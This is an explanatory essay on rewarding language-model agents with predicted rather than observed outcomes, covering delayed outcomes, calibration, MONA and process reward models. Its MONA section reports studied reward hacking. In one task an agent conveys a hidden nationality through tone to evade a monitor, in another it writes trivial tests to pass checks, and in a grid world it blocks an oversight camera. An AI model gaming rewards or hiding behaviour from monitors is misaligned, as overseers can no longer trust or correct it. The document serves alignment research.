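# Rewarding language-model agents with predicted rather than observed outcomes

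## Why the outcome often comes too late to be the reward

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, taking an action such as querying a database or messaging a customer, reading the result, and then acting again. Developers increasingly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a numerical score, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can score the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or a program with tests, in seconds. Much commercial and scientific work cannot be scored this way because the result that matters arrives weeks or months after the agent has finished. One alternative is to have another model forecast the result and to train the agent on that forecast. The score is then a predicted reward, whereas an observed reward comes from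 the outcome itself.

### How a score changes the agent

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each action the agent might take next. A "rollout" is one complete attempt at a task, and the "reward" is the score that attempt receives.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds 25%. Training raises the probability of whatever earned more, so it pushes the model toward showing suggestions only when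 p exceeds 25%, without an explicit instruction to do so.

A common method for longer tasks is to sample several rollouts of the same task and subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) use this plain form, but many versions, including the one in *SVoT* (2026), also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the text the model produced in a rollout more probable when the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

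*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) reports a group of four rollouts by an agent that buys produce for a simulated wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The policy ran one business to the end of the quarter four times, each time from the same restored state on the morning of Day 60. The quarter closed at −$2,725, −$2,883, −$3,725 and −$3,737. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if it beat −$3,632, the result of an earlier run by another model from the same morning, and 0 otherwise. The rewards were therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average (0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (also 0.5) gives +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforced the first two rollouts even though all four lost money.

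Because only differences within the group count, a group with identical rewards provides no training signal, as *NGRPO* (2025) explains. This happens often. Of the 16 groups that Bansal and colleagues used in training, seven had no rollout that beat the earlier run, and in one all four rollouts beat it, so half the groups provided no signal. They also tried using dollar profits as the reward, with about −$65,000 for any rollout that crashed. A single crash lowered the group average so much that the other three rollouts all received large positive advantages, even when their profits were more than $3,000 below the earlier run's. With dollar rewards, the share of rollouts that ran to completion fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% with the one-or-zero reward.

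### Long rollouts and late outcomes

The wholesaler's quarter is a long rollout with a single reward at the end. This is the usual setting for language agents, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) builds it into its definition of the problem. Credit is hard to assign because a rollout may contain hundreds of actions, and the final reward doesn't show what each one contributed. *RELACE* (2026) tries to fix this by rescoring every action once the outcome is known. The outcome still arrives in time to be the reward, because the ninety days are simulated as fast as the computer can run them and the trainer has the true result when it updates the policy.

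When an outcome comes late, the rollout ends before the result exists. Suppose a company that sells software subscriptions uses a support agent, and a customer writes in because invoices no longer export. The agent looks at the account, tries a fix, perhaps offers a credit, and the conversation closes after twenty minutes. Ninety days later the customer renews or cancels. The company wants to train the agent for renewal, but nobody can compute a reward from it when the rollout ends. Group-relative scoring adds a problem that waiting doesn't solve. It requires four attempts at the same conversation, but the real customer takes part in only one, so the other three never get an outcome.

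Sales outcomes can also arrive late. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a company-run trial of a sales agent on 100 websites. The trial counted revenue net of refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after its five-month run ended. On sites that collect sales leads, a lead counted as qualified only if the client accepted it as such within 30 days. Some outcomes are missing altogether. Only 17.4% of the 4.6 million conversations in the agent's training data had an outcome attached.

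In software maintenance the question is whether code lasts. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) for 90 days and looked for signs that the project had undone them. It had undone 11.5% of those written by humans and between 6.1% and 14.5% of those written by five commercial coding agents, depending on the agent. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked individual lines. Where someone later changed a line, the change came a median of about 40 days after the merge, and most lines were still untouched when the observation ended, at least five months on. A trainer who wants survival as the outcome has to pick a cut-off date and live with it. (A change to a line need not mean that anything was wrong with it, either.)

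Research outcomes can take even longer. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) notes that validating a scientific discovery can take months. In machine-learning engineering, a single action, such as training a model, can take days. Anyone who pays for the computing can get the engineering result, but the cost adds up over many rollouts. Rollouts can share hardware while generating text, but each solution needs its own isolated machine to load data and train models, so the cost of running them grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A trainer who can afford to execute only one rollout in ten is in much the same position as one who must wait for the outcomes of the other nine, and is just as tempted to predict them. Unlike the support agent's trainer, however, this trainer gets the executed tenth back within hours or days, while the policy is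 still roughly the one that produced it.

### Waiting, measuring early, predicting

Cursor is a useful picture of what a trainer gives up by waiting, because its outcomes come fast. For Composer, its coding agent, users react within an hour of a suggested edit, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that puts a new version in front of users as often as every five hours. The speed has a technical purpose. The calculation that tells the trainer how to change the policy is valid only for rollouts that the current policy produced. After an update, the old rollouts describe a model that no longer exists. (Composer's luck may not last: its developers expect agents to work alone for longer stretches, with users checking in every few hours or less.)

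If outcomes take 90 days, a trainer who uses only fresh rollouts can make about four updates a year, compared with more than 400 a quarter on a five-hour cycle. The trainer could instead keep updating the policy while waiting and use each outcome when it arrives, but by then the policy will have changed. The standard correction weights each old action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Yang points out that this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates in between. If fifty updates each made a rare action 10% more likely, the ratio would be about 117, and a few such actions would outweigh everything else in the batch. Common algorithms clip the ratio to keep it near one, but this can leave no training signal when the two policies are that far apart.

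The second option is to reward something measurable now. For a support agent, the obvious candidate is whether it resolved the issue. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, a reference page from a company that sells such agents, separates "hard" resolution, where the customer confirms that the problem is gone, from "soft" resolution, where the customer leaves without asking for more help. Soft resolution therefore includes people who gave up. VentureBeat reported that Intercom has built reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes, and the product page for Fin, Intercom's agent, advertises 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for the newest model than for its predecessor. That is a real gain on a sensible measure, but it doesn't show how many more customers renewed.

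An early measurement can even improve while the final outcome gets worse. Before training on longer stretches of the quarter, Bansal and colleagues rewarded a single decision, how many onions to reorder after a stockout, and scored it each morning. The score rose reliably while the 90-day value of the business fell. Onions share trucks and cash with everything else the wholesaler buys, and aggressive onion orders did damage that the score didn't measure. Early signals may have helped Tannenbaum's sales agent, however. Part of its training favoured turns that came just before an early signal (a stated intent to buy, a booking or a lead), and in the trial it raised net revenue per visitor by 10.0% over having no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). The trial tested only the finished agent, so we don't know how much of that gain came from the early signals.

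The remaining option is to predict the outcome. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, compared all three options on podcast data from Spotify. The system had to learn which of 200 shows to recommend, and the outcome was the number of days, out of 60, on which a listener engaged with a newly discovered show. One version waited the full 60 days for the outcome. Until day 60 it did about as badly as a version that used a quick proxy, whether the listener came back the next day. After that it began to improve, while the proxy version kept falling further behind. A third version, which predicted the 60-day total from the listening recorded so far, did only slightly worse than an imaginary system that gets every outcome immediately. When new shows continually replaced old ones, waiting did no better than the proxy, and the predicting version lost less than half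 as much as either.

This is good evidence that prediction *can* beat both alternatives, but it offers the support agent's trainer only limited reassurance. The forecasting version owed its lead to records of earlier shows with complete 60-day histories. Without them it did about as badly as waiting, so someone still has to collect a set of full outcomes first. It also revised its forecasts daily and became fairly accurate after about ten days of listening, whereas a trainer who wants the reward the same afternoon has only a transcript and an account record. These do carry some signal. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites earlier work in which e-mails and transcripts of service calls improved forecasts of cancellation beyond contract and usage data. A language model can also change its reply to raise the forecast, whereas the recommender could only choose from a fixed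 list of podcasts.

Predicted outcomes contain errors, which Yang and colleagues split into noise and bias. Noise averages out over enough rollouts, but in their analysis no amount of further training removes the effect of bias. If the predictor overrates apologies, for example, the company's agent will learn to apologise.

### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor can be well calibrated but still discriminate poorly. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the conversations a judge gives a 70% chance of renewal do end in renewal. Discrimination means giving higher scores to work that succeeds than to work that fails. A common measure of it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked success outscores a randomly picked failure, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

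Suppose that 70 of 100 customers renew. A judge that gives every conversation 70% has perfect calibration but no discrimination. It is useless as a reward, because every rollout in a group gets the same score and every advantage is zero. Now suppose that the judge gives 20% to each of the 70 who renew and 10% to each of the 30 who cancel. Its calibration is poor, since everyone to whom it gave 20% renewed, but it ranks every renewal above every cancellation. In a group with two renewals and two cancellations, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as the true outcomes would have given.

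Calibration starts to matter when the reward weighs the forecast against something else, such as a cost. Suppose a renewal is worth $1,000 and a $200 credit raises the chance of renewal from 50% to 80%. The credit brings in $300 on average, more than it costs, so it is worth offering. A judge that shrinks every difference to a tenth of its size would put the gain at three percentage points, or $30, and an agent trained on its scores would learn never to offer the credit.

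A high AUC can also overstate how useful a predictor is for choosing between rollouts. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict, at the time of merging, whether anyone would later modify a file containing agent-written code. Predictions based on the code itself had an AUC of 0.70, while those based on the file's size and recent changes had an AUC of 0.78. But a file's recent history is the same whatever the agent writes, so it can't distinguish between four rollouts that edit the same file. Similarly, a judge of support conversations could learn that large, long-standing customers tend to renew. It could then have a respectable AUC across the whole customer base but be no help in choosing between four replies to the same customer.

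## The case for rewarding a prediction, and what it assumes

A rollout τ is everything the agent read and did, and Y is the outcome. For the support agent, Y is 1 if the customer renews after ninety days and 0 if not. A predicted reward is an estimate of E[Y | τ], the average of Y over all cases that would have produced the same rollout. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the chance of success given the rollout. The estimate can come from a small classifier, a language model that outputs a probability, or a simulation run fifty times.

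Other training scores don't predict a later outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a helpfulness model that Meta trained on pairs of responses, with expert annotators choosing the better of each pair. Its preference score estimates which response an annotator would choose, so what happens to the user afterwards doesn't affect whether it is correct. A unit test result is an observation, made by running the code. An early metric, such as the customer's confirmation that invoices export again, is also an observation, and becomes a predicted reward only if the company uses old records to convert it into a chance of renewal.

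A critic is easy to confuse with a predicted reward. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a critic alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect from a given point, then subtract that estimate from the reward the agent actually gets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that adding or removing a term that doesn't depend on the sampled action leaves the expected update unchanged. A bad critic used this way therefore makes training noisier, whereas a bad predicted reward changes what the agent learns. By the same logic, a judge that overrates every reply to a customer by ten points does no harm, because subtracting the group's average score removes the error.

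The definition is harder to apply when the rewarded outcome also stands for something else. Han and colleagues also trained a model called P[Love] to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a response. If Meta wants hearts, this is a predicted reward. But they chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in days 8 to 14, with 8% higher odds for an extra ten percentage points in the heart ratio. If the goal is retention, P[Love] predicts a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome.

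Hearts are a weak proxy for retention. Users put them on about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% increase in the best live test added only about 0.03 percentage points. If the correlation with retention is based on hearts per message and is entirely causal, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Predicting retention directly would avoid the need for a proxy, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

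### Why a perfect forecast gives the same average update

Even a predictor whose output equals E[Y | τ] exactly gives only the probability that each customer will renew, not whether they will. The strongest argument for predicted rewards is that training on these predictions pushes the agent in the same direction, on average, as training on the real outcomes, with less noise.

The simplest training rule multiplies each rollout's reward by s(τ), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that rollout more probable. (Formally, s(τ) is the gradient of the log-probability of τ under the policy.) With observed outcomes, the expected update is E[Y s(τ)]. We can take this average in two stages, first over the outcomes that might follow a particular rollout and then over rollouts. In the first stage s(τ) is fixed, so

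E[Y s(τ)] = E[ E[Y | τ] s(τ) ].

The right-hand side is the expected update with the forecast as the reward. The variances differ, however. For each parameter,

Var(Y s) = Var(E[Y | τ] s) + E[ Var(Y | τ) s² ].

The last term is the part of the outcome that remains uncertain even to someone who knows the whole rollout, for example because the customer's budget might get cut or a competitor might call. Training on the forecast removes that term. The term can't be negative, so the variance falls, or stays the same if the rollout fully determines the outcome.

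Suppose the support agent chooses between two replies with equal probability. One leads to renewal 84% of the time and the other 80%, and a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing the better reply, controls the choice. After the trainer subtracts the average reward of 0.82, a perfect forecast gives an update of exactly 0.01 on every rollout, whichever reply the agent chose. Observed renewals also give an average update of 0.01, but individual updates are +0.09, −0.09, +0.41 or −0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.19, nineteen times the average.

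The company would need about 1,450 conversations with each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them from renewals alone, at the usual 5% significance level, and would then have to wait ninety days. Comparing one conversation of each kind is close to useless, because about 70% of the time both customers renew or both cancel, and when only one renews, 43% of the time it is the customer who got the worse reply.

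The predictor still has to learn the four-point difference from past renewals, and pooling them helps. In the simplest case analysed in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), the predictor is the average of N past rewards from the same situation, and its variance is 1/N of a single reward's. The paper also reports experiments on simulated robots with random noise added to the reward. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, agents that learned from estimated rewards beat the best alternative by an average of 176% of that alternative's lead over random behaviour. Without noise, they fell about 8% short. Prediction can therefore reduce performance slightly, but it is worth using when outcomes are as noisy as renewals.

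No two support conversations are identical, so anyone building a predictor has to assume something about which differences matter. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, liken measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring a single unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. They built a predictor for Spotify on the assumption that recommendations work mainly by helping a listener form a habit with the recommended show. In offline experiments, building in this assumption reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. The saving depends on how well the assumption holds, but in one live test the resulting system raised listening from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the users it affected.

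### What the equality depends on

The derivation requires an update that is linear in the reward. Subtracting the group's average keeps it linear, but dividing by the group's standard deviation, as many trainers do, breaks the equality. In a group of four rollouts, two with the 84% reply and two with the 80% reply, perfect forecasts give advantages of +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With observed renewals, the average gap is about 0.09, so the forecasts push the agent in the right direction more than twenty times as hard. The division would magnify a four-point error in the forecasts just as much.

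The predictor also needs access to every part of the rollout that is relevant to the outcome. Suppose the agent can issue refunds through a billing tool, but the predictor reads only the chat transcript. Two rollouts with the same transcript then get the same reward, even if a refund in one made the customer much more likely to renew. The predictor can be perfectly calibrated given the transcript and still provide no training signal about refunds.

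Finally, the outcome given the rollout must not depend on how the policy behaves later. Within ninety days, the customer may write in again and get an answer from a newer version of the agent. Maystre and colleagues point out that a first recommendation of a podcast may be valuable only if later recommendations bring the show up again. They therefore define a recommendation's value by what happens if the existing system makes all the later decisions. Once the system changes, that value can change too and has to be estimated again.

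A trainer who keeps the old predictor would reward the support agent for how its predecessor handled the follow-up. Fresh outcomes would reflect the new behaviour, but if the rollout covers only the first conversation, the update still would not directly credit what the agent did in the second.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, prove a similar result for discounts to subscribers of *The Boston Globe*. They forecast each subscriber's long-term revenue from their reading and payments in the six months after the offer. The proof assumes that offers were assigned at random, given subscribers' known characteristics, that offers affect long-term revenue only through this behaviour, and that the behaviour predicts revenue as it did in older records. Under these assumptions, any rule for allocating discounts has the same average value whether measured by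 forecast or actual revenue, so the same rule is best by both measures.

They also show that a weaker condition is enough to find the best rule: for each kind of subscriber, the forecasts only have to predict correctly which of two offers is better. This result doesn't carry over completely to a language model, because the model uses the same parameters for every customer. An update that improves its replies to one customer may worsen its replies to another, and the size of each predicted difference then affects which customer gets the better replies.

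### Four premises for real predictors

No real predictor equals E[Y | τ], so the practical case for predicted rewards rests on four weaker premises.

1. **The forecasts are accurate on past work.** Some are, at least on average. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts and the rate of hearts in live tests. But that compares whole chatbots, whereas training compares replies to the same person. Language-model judges may also be badly calibrated.

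2. **Changes that raise the forecast also raise the outcome.** Past records show which conversations came before renewals, and that isn't the same as showing which conversations caused them. Yang, Eckles and colleagues imagine a type of article that only very dedicated subscribers read. If an offer persuades less dedicated subscribers to read it too, their forecasts go up although their loyalty may not. Drug regulators face the same problem when they approve a medicine because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to see whether it prevents heart attacks.

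3. **The accuracy survives training.** Training looks for whatever scores highly, and this includes replies that the predictor overrates. The 0.95 correlation came from chatbots that Meta had not directly optimised for hearts. When Han and colleagues over-optimised P[Love], the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The damage isn't always severe. When Yang and colleagues trained research agents only on predicted scores, the agents achieved about 71% of the improvement that real execution gave on unseen machine-learning competitions, using less than a third of the computing.

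4. **Late outcomes can reveal the errors.** In the full version of their method, Yang and colleagues run the real experiment for about 10% of the groups and use the results to correct the predictor. The support agent's trainer can't do this so quickly. Checking whether a new version really raised renewals from 80% to 84% takes the same 1,450 conversations per version and the same ninety days that made the outcome unusable as a reward. The company could afford this for each major release, but not for each update.

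The second premise seems to me the hardest to establish, because more records of the same kind don't help. A million old conversations can make the forecasts very accurate on old conversations, but they don't show what happens when an agent starts choosing its words to raise the forecasts.

### MONA and the overseer's foresight

So far the forecast has been a substitute for an outcome that arrives too late. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing the reward on an overseer's forecast even when the outcome is available, because an agent may get a good measured result in ways its developers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. Under MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), an action gets only its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much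 the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward at a later step, unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial tasks. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality matched the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

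With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent exceeded that limit. It learned to describe English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh applicants. A monitor that penalised references to nationality almost never detected this bias. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality on an application had little effect on its decisions.

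In another task, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the agent to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

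The third task was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could block a camera and be rewarded for two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original experiment's data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

MONA's approval score is a borderline case of a predicted reward. The overseer forecasts how useful an action will be, but a more accurate forecast of the measured result can make things worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market. The traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and so reinforce the trick. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with a simulated outcome (the reward that a frozen copy of the model earned by deciding from the summary),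 the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

The equal-gradient argument doesn't address this problem because it assumes that Y is what the trainer wants. If the support agent moves customers onto contracts that are hard to cancel, renewals will rise and an accurate predictor will reward the agent for it.

*RLHS* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite of MONA. In its experiments with AI consultants, users got better results when evaluators saw simulated consequences before rating the advice than when they rated it immediately. The two findings are compatible because they concern different failures. Simulated consequences help expose advice that sounds good but turns out badly. MONA targets plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get, so it can't prevent a single flattering answer, which needs no earlier step.

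MONA prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37" from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that the MONA agent is optimal if the approval score equals the value of the best possible continuation, and that it does at least as well as a given expert if the score equals the value of continuing as that expert would. But nobody has such scores for real work, and in early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, preferring better monitoring.

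Heath tried a more realistic version of the camera task, with a learned classifier in place of perfect approval. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what its designer intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so the low figure may be due more to the short training than to the quality of the classifier.

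## Process reward models: estimating eventual success from partial work

Training an outcome predictor requires examples of work paired with results. The support agent's trainer has to take these from old records, where each result took ninety days to observe. Examples are much quicker to produce in mathematics or a simulated web shop, because a computer can finish the same partial work many times and check every result within minutes. A process reward model learns from such examples to score each step of a rollout, usually by estimating the chance of eventual success from that step.

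### How Monte Carlo labels are made

Early process reward models learned from people who marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, which was slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with sampling:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and have a model write a solution in steps.
2. Stop after one of the steps. The problem and the solution so far are the prefix.
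3. Have a model, called the completer, write K continuations from the prefix to a final answer, with enough randomness that they differ.
4. Count the continuations that reach the right answer. Call this number k.
5. Do the same for the other steps and solutions, then train a model to predict the result from the prefix.

The share of successes is a Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success, and there are two ways to turn it into a label:

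soft label: q = k / K

hard label: q = 1 if k ≥ 1, and 0 if k = 0.

If the model predicts r for a prefix with label q, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

L = −[q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r)],

averaged over all prefixes.

Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15. The true chance could easily be 0.6 or 0.9, and halving the error would take 32 continuations. With the soft label, the loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the model predicts 0.75. It rises to 0.69 if the model predicts 0.5 and to 0.79 if it predicts 0.95. The model trains only on estimates of the true chance of success, but their sampling errors tend to cancel over many similar prefixes.

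Hard labels overestimate the chance of success, and averaging over many examples doesn't remove this bias. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K continuations succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With eight continuations, a prefix from which only one attempt in ten succeeds still gets a label of 1 about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels because these suited standard language-model software and the resulting models were about as good.

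The sampling takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires 80 continuations. Some of these are unnecessary, because fewer are needed when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard error of 0.05 takes 100 continuations when the true chance of success is 50% but only 19 when it is 95%. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, therefore start with six continuations per step and add more, up to 32, only where the estimate is still uncertain.

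Wang and colleagues used the step scores as rewards to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training with a learned reward for only the finished solution raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH.

### Eventual success and correctness

Suppose a solution multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 instead of 408. A strong completer may recheck the product, fix it and reach the right answer in seven of eight continuations. The soft label is then 0.875, which is a good forecast of the outcome but too high a grade for a wrong step. Conversely, a correct first step in a hard problem gets a low label if the completer usually goes wrong later.

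These labels are noisy as grades for individual steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from the PRM800K dataset. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models completed the solutions. The 86% agreement in *Math-Shepherd* came from easier problems and older models, which probably corrected themselves less often.

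In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen group compared three sources of labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each: Monte Carlo estimates, the judgments of a larger language model, and the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each version on ProcessBench and in a best-of-8 test. In ProcessBench, the model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none, and the F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. In the best-of-8 test, the model picks one of eight solutions and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct.

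| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests, as expected if Monte Carlo labels teach a model to forecast success and human labels teach it to find mistakes. But the best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%, more than any of the three. Stronger evidence comes from solutions that contain an error but still end with the right answer. An accurate forecast of success would not penalize the error, because these solutions did succeed. A model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

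If only the final result matters, the chance of success is the right target, because it is the expected outcome given the work so far. If a right answer with faulty reasoning is worthless, as in a proof, the trainer should reward correct steps instead.

Most work on label noise has aimed at correctness. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but training on the rest gave about the same ProcessBench performance as training on the full set of judge labels. They then trained their final 7-billion-parameter model on a larger dataset filtered in the same way. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in the best-of-8 test, finally beating the majority vote.

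Xie and colleagues used a judge to find continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step being tested, and counted these as failures. They then trained a model, replaced the labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, and trained again. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the first change and 57.4 after both.

The changes also raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, even though counting recoveries as failures should make the labels worse forecasts, since the agent may well recover in the same way. Xie and colleagues scored each solution by averaging over its steps, which may have put the original Monte Carlo labels at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that a forecast made at the last step already accounts for all the earlier steps, and they found that models trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions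 when only the last score counted.

### The label depends on who finishes the work

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance that one particular policy will succeed. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly. Let r be the predicted chance of success, q₁ the true chance for the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ the true chance for the policy now in use. Then

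r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

More training data can shrink the first term but doesn't affect the second. On maths problems with pictures, Qiao and colleagues found prediction errors centred on zero when the problems resembled the training data and the same policy had produced the training and test labels. When a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the predictions were too high on average.

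If completing the work with a stronger policy overestimates the agent's chance of success by a constant amount, subtracting the group's average reward removes the error. But the stronger policy may also do best after different steps. Suppose a problem can be solved by a substitution or by a long calculation. A strong completer succeeds 90% of the time after the substitution and 70% after starting the calculation, while the agent in training succeeds 20% and 60% of the time, respectively. Even a perfect predictor of the strong completer's success would reward the agent for choosing the substitution, which would cut the agent's success rate from 60% to 20%.

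Training changes the policy, so it can create a mismatch even if there was none at the start. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' reward model was better than a majority vote at choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem (37.3% against 35.1%), but afterwards it was worse (41.1% against 42.3%). They suspect that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the improved policy, although over-optimisation could have a similar effect.

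A mismatch between how a reward model is trained and how it is used is not always harmful. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model explore a simulated web shop, household and science laboratory. They arranged its attempts as a tree and labelled each state with the average result of the attempts that passed through it. They then used a reward model trained on these labels to choose among five attempts at each task, across nine kinds of task, some of which were not in its training data. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 8.8 points. The same reward model, without retraining, raised a 70-billion-parameter model's average score by 12.6 points. These results are encouraging, but choosing among five finished attempts puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than training an agent on its scores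 does.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends rewarding a step by how much it changes the chance of success under a separate "prover" policy. The choice of prover matters because the chance of success never changes under one that always succeeds or always fails. When used in search to choose among candidate steps or answers, this reward gave more than 8% higher accuracy than scoring finished answers and was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

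### Promise and progress in agent tasks

Correctness is harder to define for agents than for mathematics. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and immediately presses "back". The click was a mistake, but it did almost no harm. Another agent may have to leave the page where it wants to comment to log in, which looks like a detour but is necessary.

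They therefore score an action by its promise, which is the chance of eventual success after the action, and its progress, which is the change in that chance. An action that raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.75 has a promise of 0.75 and progress of +0.15. One that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.80 has a higher promise, 0.80, but negative progress, −0.10.

The difference matters if the trainer adds up rewards over a rollout. If the reward is promise, ten steps at 0.8 total 8 and two steps at 0.8 total 1.6, so the agent gets more reward for taking extra steps. Progress rewards add up to the final estimated chance of success minus the initial one, however many steps the agent takes.

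AgentPRM is a single model that predicts promise, with an extra loss term that penalizes errors in the difference between successive predictions. Its labels also need less sampling, because Xi and colleagues don't run new continuations from every step. They use the actual result as the target for the last step and build the targets for earlier steps from the model's own predictions for the steps that follow. This technique, temporal-difference learning, reduces sampling noise but introduces the model's errors into its training data.

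Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM by using it to choose among an agent's candidate actions. With the widest search, a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 76.0 in a simulated web shop using AgentPRM, compared with 54.5 using a model of promise alone and 57.0 using a model trained to score finished rollouts. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the corresponding scores were 56.7, 44.3 and 43.3. In BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM had almost no advantage over promise alone (89.8 against 89.1).

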